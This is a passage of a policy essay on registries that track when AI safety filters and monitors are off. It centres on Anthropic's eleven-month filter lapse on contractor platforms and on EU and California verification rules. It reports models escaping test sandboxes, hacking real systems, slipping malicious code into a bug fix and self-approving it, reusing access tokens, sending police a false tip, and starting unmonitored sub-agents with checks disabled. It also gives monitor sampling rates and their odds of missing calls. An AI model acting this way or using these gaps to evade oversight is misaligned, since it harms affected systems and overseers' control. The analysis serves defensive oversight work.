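The training is part of the model, so a crashed server or a wrong setting can't remove it, but a *jailbreak* (a prompt designed to get around a model's rules) may defeat it. The other layers are separate software, so each would need a registry entry that covers its failed states. They also depend on each other. For example, people and programs can't review what a filter flagged if the filter doesn't record it.

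Anthropic's section on the filters covers how they work, how often they block legitimate requests, how much computing power they use and how the company plans to improve them. It does not cover what happens to a request when a filter times out or crashes. Microsoft does publish this for the filter around OpenAI's models on Azure. If that filter fails, the request goes through.

The closest thing to a registry in Anthropic's public documents is a list of how much of its internal use the company monitors. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, gives the rates.

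| Internal traffic | Share that a monitor checks |
|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning, from common agent software | All |
| Answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls, from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

These figures are specific enough for a program to test by comparing the number of calls of each kind with the number the monitor read. They also show why "monitored" is too vague for an entry. If an agent makes 100 calls that fall only under the 0.2 percent rule, and the monitor picks calls independently, the chance that it reads at least one of them is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. The chance reaches one half after about 350 calls.

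The list is not a strict registry, though, and developers have a good reason not to publish a complete one. An attacker could use it to learn which surface to try and how to make its filter fail. Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring, but according to ai.rud.is, the company describes them only in an unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. An outside auditor could still read a confidential registry.

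### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic uses outside vendors to hire people who converse with its models and rate their answers. In May 2025, it released its first models protected by the biological-weapons filters. From then until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from these human feedback platforms. Anthropic disclosed this in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026).

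About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. Most could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate fixed answers. The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these people, and many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that such an attacker could probably have been hired, for example as a *red-teamer*, who deliberately tries to make a model misbehave.

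The internal-use flag caused this by turning off both blocking and logging. That disabled two layers, because the reviewers never received what the filters would have flagged. In effect, the flag also gave 50,000 people an exemption that was supposed to require vetting by Anthropic. The model's training was still in place, but the company had added the filters because it didn't want to rely on training alone.

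The transcripts had survived, so Anthropic could look for misuse afterward. It had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people had sent during the period.

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms | 757 | Not reported |
| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| From everyone else | 62 | All |
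| Total | 1,197 | |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes. This is good evidence about the 62 transcripts but weaker evidence about red-teaming, the job Anthropic thought an attacker could have used as cover. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* bound, a clean sample of 30 is compatible with as many as 34 bad transcripts among the 378. There is no particular reason to think there were that many, but a few people could have read the remaining 348 in a few days. The review would also have missed any dangerous conversation that Sonnet 5 did not flag.

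Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the lapse increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The experts it consulted in 2025 thought that a model would help a weapons project mostly through repeated interactions over a long time. The blogger thezvi disagrees in *Anthropic Risk Report*, arguing that one good answer could be enough for someone stuck on a single step. If thezvi is right, the fact that most conversations were short is not very reassuring, and Anthropic's conclusion depends mainly on the transcripts that staff read.

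The lapse also affected an earlier safety assessment. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk that its models would help individuals or small groups obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It based that rating partly on the filters and on "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions", both of which were missing on the feedback platforms at the time. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the February risk to "low" and acknowledged an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

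### An entry that would have exposed the flag

Whether a registry would have caught this is a matter of inference, because nobody has tried one in a comparable case. Here is an invented entry that would have made the flag's effects visible:

```yaml
control: biological-weapons-filter
surfaces:
  public app:               {block: yes, log: yes}
  programming interface:    {block: yes, log: yes}
  human feedback platforms: {block: yes, log: yes}
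  staff research tools:     {block: no,  log: yes}
switches:
  internal-use flag:
    turns_off: [block]
    allowed_on: [staff research tools]
    approved_by: head of safeguards
    expires: after 30 days
never: blocking and logging both off
test: every 10 minutes, on each surface, send a marked phrase
      that the filter scores as harmful; expect a log record
```

The most useful line may be `turns_off`, because filling it in correctly requires finding out what the flag does. An engineer who read the code would have seen that the flag turned off two things. If the entry had listed both, a program could have compared them with the `never` line and reported a conflict, without knowing where the flag was used. But an engineer who trusted the flag's name, or remembered only that it stopped the blocking, would have written the entry above, and it would have passed the check.

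Using the `allowed_on` line, a program could also have checked each platform's settings and found the flag on one where the entry did not permit it. But the word "internal" is ambiguous, because Anthropic's own teams used the same infrastructure as the contractors and someone could reasonably have considered all of it internal. An entry would need to specify the people as well as the platform, for example "employees only".

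The test is the only check that needs no one to understand the flag, because a marked phrase sent from a contractor's account would have left no log record. (On staff tools, where the entry permits requests to pass, a log record is still the right result to look for.)

### The surface that nobody counted

All of this assumes that the entry included the human feedback platforms, which it might well not have. According to The Next Web, Anthropic later wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". If the report's writers had also written the registry, they would probably have left them out there too. The entry would have covered every state on every listed surface, the tests would all have passed, and the February rating would have looked even more secure.

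Copying the list from a policy document would not have helped. For known kinds of biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous through "product surfaces" or stolen models. A platform where contractors rate answers is neither a product surface nor a stolen model. The policy mentions contractors, and internal tools with fewer restrictions than products, only in its recommendations for a later stage, when AI can automate the work of top research teams. This version took effect in July 2026, about three months after the lapse ended.

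The list of surfaces should therefore come from actual traffic. Every request to a model, whoever sends it, ends up on a server that runs the model, and that server can count it. For each day, a program can then check that

requests answered = requests filtered + requests with an approved exemption

If a developer answers more requests than it has filtered or exempted, some are reaching the model without a filter or an approved exemption, even if nobody knows where they come from. Over eleven months, 133 million exchanges come to about 400,000 a day. If a developer answered 10 million requests a day, filtered 9.5 million and had approved exemptions for 100,000, the gap of 400,000 would be hard to overlook.

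The exemptions have to come from a list of approved people and organizations. If the program instead counted every request with the internal-use flag as exempt, the contractors' 400,000 requests would be included and the two sides would match. A program that used that list would have found tens of thousands of users on the platforms who were not on it.

Counting by surface alone can also hide problems. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a password that lets software call a model. They used it to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, which was reachable without the blocking filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Because this access ran through the vendors'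 environment, the daily total might have looked normal. A count for each combination of model and surface would have shown a model on a surface where nobody had approved it.

Anthropic has a related goal, which it calls "eyes on everything". It plans to log all critical AI development activities, and have AI search the logs for problems, by the time its models can automate research. These logs would be a good source for the list of surfaces. But someone will have to decide which activities are critical, and a year ago they might have left out the human feedback platforms.

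### Turning safeguards off on purpose

The contractors had unfiltered models by accident, but some testers need them. A filter that blocks hacking would prevent evaluators from measuring how well a model can hack, so they often turn it off. Several of these tests went wrong in 2026.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment, or *sandbox*. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were running without their cyber safeguards in another organization's test environment, which was supposed to have no internet connection but did. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office in the US House of Representatives said Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs. The office complained that the company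 hadn't fully answered questions about which period, models and kinds of test these covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave models internet access for a cybersecurity challenge, which it ran 122 times between 25 and 28 July. In ten of the runs, models acted against real targets. Of the 19 separate actions, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber filters disabled, took two. In the most serious case, ai.rud.is reports, a model tried to add malicious code to an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, then used a second account to approve its own change.

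Everyone involved knew that the safeguards were off. A registry entry that read "cyber filter: off, approved for testing" would have been accurate, but it would not have prevented the incidents. Safety depended on the protection that was supposed to replace the filter. In the three incidents from July, that protection was mainly the configuration of the test environment, and Anthropic concluded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

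An entry for reduced safeguards should therefore list what replaces them. Here is an invented example:

```yaml
state: reduced safeguards
allowed_for: one named model, tester and test
ends: when the test ends, or after 7 days
turned_off: [cyber filter]
still_on: [biological-weapons filter, logging]
required_instead:
  sealed network: before every run, try to reach an outside
                  address; start only if the attempt fails
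  live monitor: read each action first; able to stop the run
if the monitor stops replying: stop the run
if the test needs the internet: separate approval, with a list
                  of permitted targets enforced by the network
```

The network check would have stopped the runs that led to the July incidents if it had run inside the same environment as the model. It would not have stopped an escape like the one at OpenAI, where the environment was sealed until a model found a way out. The live monitor is meant for such escapes. The last line is for tests like the British one, where a sealed network would defeat the purpose of the test.

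Anthropic now asks outside testers for much of this. By default, the test environment must have no connection except to the model, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They should also first have the model try to break out of the environment under close supervision. They should confirm that the challenge can be solved, because a model given an impossible task tends to try other ways to complete it. During the run, a monitor must watch the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. If the model exceeds its permitted limits, the monitor must alert a person and end the exercise.

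In the July incidents, the testers had told Claude that it had no internet access. When Claude found signs that it did, it may have interpreted them in a way that let it keep believing its targets were simulated. Anthropic now also advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured and the statement is false. A registry has the same weakness as the statement, because people who read that a network is sealed may stop looking for signs that it isn't.

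For its own tests, Anthropic has built a classifier to detect attempts to escape or probe the environment. The classifier blocks such an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation and extended its after-the-fact review of logs to most other internal use of its most advanced models as agents. It was still building its controls on how employees run agents at the end of August.

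These measures were not enough. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic cut web access in all its internal tests in October after four more incidents. Claude had exploited server flaws, reused access tokens and sent the police an invented tip. Anthropic described the impact as minimal. Cutting access makes some tests less realistic, but it is much easier to verify. A program can check in a second whether a network is closed, while deciding whether a model with web access has stayed within its task requires judging every action.

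Agents can also end up with reduced safeguards that nobody chose. Anthropic's August report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and none of the agents were under automated monitoring. People discovered the problem when one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this without a monitoring record. A registry entry could require that an agent never start another agent with fewer controls than its own. Anthropic now has blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, though its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of such computers.

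### A filter can run and still miss

Even if the registry is complete, the traffic adds up and every test phrase appears in the log, the filter may still miss a real request for help with a weapon, because a test phrase shows only that the filter responds to that phrase. By the time Anthropic introduced its filters, red-teaming, including a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find flaws, had turned up a few potentially effective jailbreaks. The company fixed those, but nobody can list the ones that remain.

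Monitors have the same limitation. Anthropic's log monitoring has a second stage that removes false alarms, so staff have to read only about 50 cases a week. According to thezvi's account of the company's evaluations, this stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the genuine problems. A registry would have listed the second stage as working throughout.

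The main argument against spending much effort on registries is that developers have few people who understand these filters, and filling in failure states takes time they could spend looking for jailbreaks. A simple calculation seems to support this view. Suppose a filter runs on 99 percent of traffic and catches 90 percent of the dangerous requests it reads. If dangerous requests are spread evenly across traffic, it blocks about 89 percent of them. Extending the filter to all traffic raises this to 90 percent, while improving it to catch 95 percent of the dangerous requests it reads raises it to 94 percent.

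But attackers who can choose where to send dangerous requests won't spread them evenly. Someone who finds the unfiltered 1 percent will send everything there, and improving the filter won't stop them. Against such an attacker, a developer is only as well protected as its weakest surface. thezvi similarly argues that if someone claimed to have beaten Anthropic's filters, there would be a good chance that they had avoided the filters rather than defeated them.

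The record of the lapse also supports this. While the feedback platforms were unfiltered, Anthropic was running a bug bounty, watching public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and testing its filters with red-teamers. These methods test how effective a filter is, and none of them exposed the gap in eleven months. A bounty hunter who attacks the filter on the public app doesn't find out whether a platform for contractors has one.

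Anthropic's experience with its training environments is evidence for both sides. Models practice on these tasks, some of which accidentally reward cheating. In April 2026, the company stopped all changes to the environments for about a month, required them to meet an agreed specification, and had every repaired one recertified before use. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in the training mix for problems such as broken tasks and wrong settings. That is a high rate for environments already in use, and it suggests that a systematic check of existing safeguards would also find faults, although a month-long freeze is disruptive.

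In the same episode, automated checks were flagging environments faster than people could deal with them by the spring, and reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. A registry that tested hundreds of entries every ten minutes could easily cause the same problem. If its alarms go to the team that investigates jailbreaks, the registry would make the filters worse.

AI may reduce the work of building a registry. For the August report, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and the company's code, and asked it to review the draft assessment of misalignment risk. The review took 24 minutes and produced criticisms that the company accepted as fair. A model with the same access could probably search the code for every setting that weakens a filter and draft a registry entry for each. Mythos 5 began its review by pointing out its conflict of interest as a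 Claude model judging an assessment of Claude models. The conflict would matter even more if the model were listing the controls on itself, so a person would need to compare its list with the traffic.

The objection about wasted effort is therefore strongest against a registry of every safety control. A registry is much easier to justify for the few filters whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, and work on those can start with a simpler daily comparison of the requests answered with the requests the filters checked. This comparison needs no agreed list of states, and it would probably have exposed the gap on the feedback platforms in its first week.

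## Could a registry verify regulatory commitments?

A registry could verify that an AI developer files its reports on time and that a named filter runs wherever the developer promised it would. It could not verify compliance with the clauses that matter most for safety, because lawmakers and companies wrote those with words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable".

### What binds developers today

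The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk". These companies can use the safety chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they meet these duties. Following the code supports a company's claim that it has obeyed the Act but does not prove it.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. It can also restrict access to a model and fine a company up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. SCL's *EU General-Purpose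 AI Code of Practice now available* reports that enforcement starts in 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began.

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation.

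Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, but California can enforce any promise from the policy that Anthropic includes in the framework it publishes under SB 53.

### Eight clauses, sorted

| Duty | Source | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Send the AI Office an updated safety report within five business days of approving it | EU code | Program |
| Publish a report with certain items by the time a new model is deployed | SB 53 | Program |
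| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it | SB 53 | Expert help |
| Describe every safety mitigation and its limitations | EU code | Expert help |
| Log all critical AI development activities | Anthropic's plans | Expert help |
| Use "appropriate" safety mitigations | EU code | Judgment |
| Proceed only if a model's risks are "acceptable" | EU code | Judgment |
| Make a strong argument that products won't make individuals or small teams much more dangerous | Anthropic's policy | Judgment |

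A program could check the EU deadline by comparing the approval date with the date the AI Office received the report. The Office knows when the report arrived, but the developer supplies the approval date and could delay its own approval. The Office can also allow up to 15 extra business days if it thinks the developer is acting in good faith, so the program would need a record of those decisions.

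A program can check that the California report includes the required items, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. However, the law's definition of "deploy" excludes giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. This exclusion would probably cover platforms where contractors rate answers, so a developer could fully comply while thousands of contractors used a model without its filters.

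Before anyone can check whether the incident deadline was met, someone must decide whether the incident qualifies. Under SB 53, stolen model weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which takes an expert to judge. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. SB 53 did not cover this, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The EU code has a broader category for serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day deadline. Even so, according to 高, a leading member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

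Both deadlines run from the day the developer becomes aware of the incident. A registry could help establish that day if each failed test sends the filter's owner a dated alert. For example, an alert from May would be evidence against a developer's claim that it first discovered in June that the filter had stopped working.

An engineer with access to the code and traffic records could check whether a list of mitigations is complete. A program could do much of this check, but a person would have to decide whether the developer had described the limitations fairly. Anthropic's logging plan is similar in that an expert must decide which activities are critical before a program can count how many of them have logs.

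Even an expert with full access could not determine on technical grounds alone whether the last three duties had been met. The EU code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", which leaves open what is suitable. Experts might establish that a filter blocks 95 percent of test attacks. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm the other 5 percent could do and how many legitimate users it obstructs.

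"Acceptable" is a little more precise. A developer must usually define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, and justify how it uses them. A program could compare a test score with the next tier, but the developer chose both the test and the tier. Anthropic's clause has no number, and the company phrased it as a recommendation to developers, which binds the company less than a promise would.

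A registry could still supply evidence for these judgments. The EU code requires developers to leave a safety margin that accounts for mitigations being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Registry records would show how often and for how long each filter had been off. A developer could not defend a margin based on a few minutes of downtime after an eleven-month lapse like Anthropic's.

A registry could best check a requirement to run a named filter on a named surface, but none of the eight duties includes one. The EU code lists filtering only as an example of a mitigation. A developer would have to volunteer a commitment such as "the biological-weapons filter reads every request, including contractors' requests, except those from users on an approved list". A program could then check it every day by comparing the requests answered with the requests filtered.

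The EU code also requires developers to keep track of their key safety decisions, but they need not do so "in one medium or place" and may assemble the records when the AI Office asks. This saves paperwork, but records that a company assembles on request are weaker evidence than records it kept all along. The same code gives a good reason to keep records early. By the time a company notices a serious incident, the relevant information may be lost or overwritten.

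### Rules as code in banking

British financial regulators have tried turning reporting rules into code. Banks send them many reports, which cost the industry billions of pounds a year. From 2018, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England ran pilots of *Digital Regulatory Reporting* with several banks. In the prototypes, a reporting rule, such as one about mortgages, became a program that ran on a bank's own data and produced the report.

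The prototypes worked for the rules they covered, but the savings were harder to establish. Banks store the same facts in different ways, so before a shared program can count "mortgages above 90 percent of the property's value", every bank has to match its records to one definition of a mortgage and one way of valuing a property. Banks have to pay for this expensive matching before they save anything.

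The regulators moved to a joint program with the industry, Transforming Data Collection, which worked on clearer definitions and better design of particular reports. They did not go on to replace bank reports with code. Separately, ISDA, the derivatives trade association, developed shared code that firms can use to report their trades.

AI developers would face the same problem with words such as "surface", "request" and "monitored". Their one advantage is that there are only a few of them. But a program can read the prices, dates and names that make up most of a derivatives report, and a rule about "appropriate" safeguards contains nothing comparable.

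### OSCAL as evidence for the AI Act

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) proposes using OSCAL, NIST's format for security controls, to show compliance with the AI Act. It adds 16 properties to the format. Nine describe a check, including what it measures, the threshold, and whether a failure should stop the work. Four link the check to a risk, a remedy, a policy, and an objective. The other three record why the threshold is defensible.

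The system has three layers. The policy layer is a set of OSCAL files that contain the checks. While a model trains or runs, seven probes in the evidence layer record details such as the software in use and fingerprints of the data. The enforcement layer calculates each measurement, compares it with the threshold, then logs the result, sends a warning or halts the process.

The first test used a simple credit-scoring model and a public dataset of 1,000 people. Four of its five checks passed. The fifth, which compared outcomes for different age groups, failed because the ratio was 0.286 and the policy required more than 0.50.

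For the gender check, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues report a ratio of 0.818, just above the threshold of 0.80. But they also report rates of 35.16 percent for women and 27.68 percent for men, and the ratio of those is 0.787, which would fail. They do not explain the difference. A program that checks only whether the ratio is a valid number in the right format would accept either figure.

The second test used a downloaded model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The system produced 37 results, broken down by patients' age and gender, but the paper doesn't report the scores. This test mainly shows that the same software can work with a very different kind of model.

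Neither test involved a language model, and Cilla Ugarte and colleagues exclude models with systemic risk, which are the ones the EU's safety code covers. Their system checks models before release, and they suggest monitoring after release only as later work. The `enforcement_mode` property determines what happens when a *model* fails a check, but none of the format's 16 properties covers a check that itself times out or crashes, so the format would need further additions to serve as a strict registry.

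Measurement would also be harder, because nobody has a complete list of dangerous requests on which to score a biological-weapons filter, whereas anyone with the credit data can calculate the gender ratio exactly. The `threshold_justification` property may be the most useful idea for frontier models, because a developer required to fill it in would have to give a number and a reason for calling a risk "acceptable".

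Cilla Ugarte founded the company that maintains the software, but anyone can inspect and run the code. The proposal is less urgent than it was in April, when the paper gave August 2026 as the date for the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The EU has since postponed those rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

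### Trusting a registry that outsiders cannot read

Developers are unlikely to publish complete registries, but outsiders can still check parts of one.

| Method | What it proves | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor inspects the registry | The entries matched the evidence the auditor saw | The auditor |
| The developer publishes a dated fingerprint of the registry | Nobody has edited that version since | Whoever keeps the list of fingerprints |
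| Servers sign a record of their software | A particular server loaded a particular program | The maker of the security chip |
| A tester sends surprise requests | A surface behaved correctly at that moment | The tester |

**Auditors** can see the most, but a company usually chooses and pays its own. Even an independent auditor may need the company's help. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR also relied on a model from the same family as those that had carried out the attack. Few outsiders could afford such an investigation without the company's cooperation, though neither the credits nor the model makes METR's findings wrong.

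Governments so far have little capacity to verify commitments themselves. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. California passed two laws in September to create a supply of qualified outsiders. One requires the state to certify independent verification organizations by January 2028. The other creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that these audits include assessments of the "internal controls" a company needs to comply with state law, a phrase that fairly describes what a registry contains. A software trade association objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

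**Fingerprints** rely on a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. Each day, the developer would publish

c = H(r, registry)

where H is the hash function and r is a long random number that stops outsiders from guessing the contents and testing their guesses. An auditor who later receives r and the registry can recalculate c. If it matches, the developer has not changed that day's file since. A developer that had left its contractor platforms out of the January registry could not quietly add them in August.

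This does not show that any entry was true in January. A dishonest developer could also publish fingerprints of two registries and later reveal whichever looked better, so a regulator should accept only one fingerprint per developer per day.

A developer can also reveal a single entry. It calculates a fingerprint of each entry, then combines the fingerprints in pairs, repeating until one is left, which it publishes. With 1,024 entries, this takes ten rounds (2¹⁰ = 1,024). To prove that an entry was in the registry, the developer shows that entry and ten fingerprints. If each entry has its own random number, the outsider learns nothing about the contents of the other 1,023.

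**Signed records** come from a chip in the server that takes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs it with a secret key. The auditor can compare this with the fingerprint of the approved filter program. But a flag that turns the filter off may be in a settings file that the chip doesn't fingerprint, so the signature would still look correct. The records also can't reveal a server that the developer left out of the scheme. Both gaps are reasons for servers to also sign their daily counts of answered and filtered requests.

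**Surprise tests** require the least trust in the developer, if the testers use ordinary accounts that the developer can't recognize. Suppose a developer has 20 surfaces, one without a filter, and a tester tries five at random each month. The tester has a 25 percent chance of finding the gap in any month and about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.75¹¹) over eleven months. But the tester needs access to all 20 surfaces, including those for contractors and staff, so the developer still has to provide a complete list.

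The methods work better together. For example, if the developer has to publish the fingerprint before a surprise test, it can't rewrite the entry after failing.

### Firms that promise less

SB 53 fines developers that break their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer promises a working filter on every platform and another promises "appropriate safeguards". If both leave a platform unfiltered, the first has clearly broken its promise, but the second may not have. A registry would strengthen the incentive to be vague, because it makes precise promises easier to check. Developers might write entries only for filters they know will pass, or define a filter's required behavior so narrowly that it can't fail.

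The best reply is that an outside party should decide which entries a registry must contain. In November 2026, California's government published recommendations along these lines, which are not yet law. The state would set baseline standards, and independent testers would check companies throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

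Detailed government rules could quickly go out of date. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, defends SB 53's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the state verifies their claims. One reason it gives is that early rules might entrench policies that don't work. A reasonable compromise would be for the state to choose the questions and let developers decide the answers. For example, every developer would have to state where its biological-weapons filter runs and what happens when it times out, but could choose the time limit. Vague answers would then at least be easy to compare with precise ones.

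Firms can also revise their promises. The EU code requires a changelog that describes how and why a framework has changed. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a "material" change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it can weaken a safeguard before explaining why. A nuclear plant's operator, by contrast, ordinarily needs the regulator's approval before changing the plant's technical specifications.

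A registry can make a weakened promise hard to miss, though it can't prevent one. Changing "all surfaces" to "all public surfaces" adds a single word, which a person could overlook in a long document but a program would find at once. Daily fingerprints would also help the Attorney General find changes that a developer never announced because it considered them immaterial. Regulators could also require notice before a developer weakens any entry for the few filters that guard against catastrophe.

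Publishing the failure states would help attackers, but both sets of rules already let developers withhold details from the public. The EU's AI Office receives the full framework, while the public may get only a summary. SB 53 lets developers redact text for reasons such as cybersecurity or public safety. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. A cryptographic hash of the original, recorded at the time of redaction, would prove that nobody had altered it since.

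Secrecy can also hide embarrassing gaps, so an auditor needs to read the redacted parts. But a regulator that held every developer's full registry would be an attractive target for hackers. It would be safer for auditors to read the files on the developer's premises and for the regulator to keep only the fingerprints.

### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Two international initiatives in November 2026 called for independent checks. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed one of them, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign.

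On 30 November, the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain hopes to win agreement on common safeguards during its 2027 G20 presidency and will put this ahead of its own AI law.

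Whether a company has kept the Paris Call's promise to test "where appropriate" is a matter of judgment, since the company can decide that a test would not be appropriate. The outline of the Manchester Compact doesn't specify who would do the checks, how often, or whether they would cover internal tools as well as products. "Incident reporting" is also too vague to check. The EU and California already have different deadlines and definitions, so a single break-in could be reportable in one but not the other.

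Governments could make some regulatory commitments checkable without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. For example, they could require a developer to be able to stop every running copy of a model within ten minutes. An inspector could test this by timing a shutdown drill, provided the developer's list of running copies was complete.
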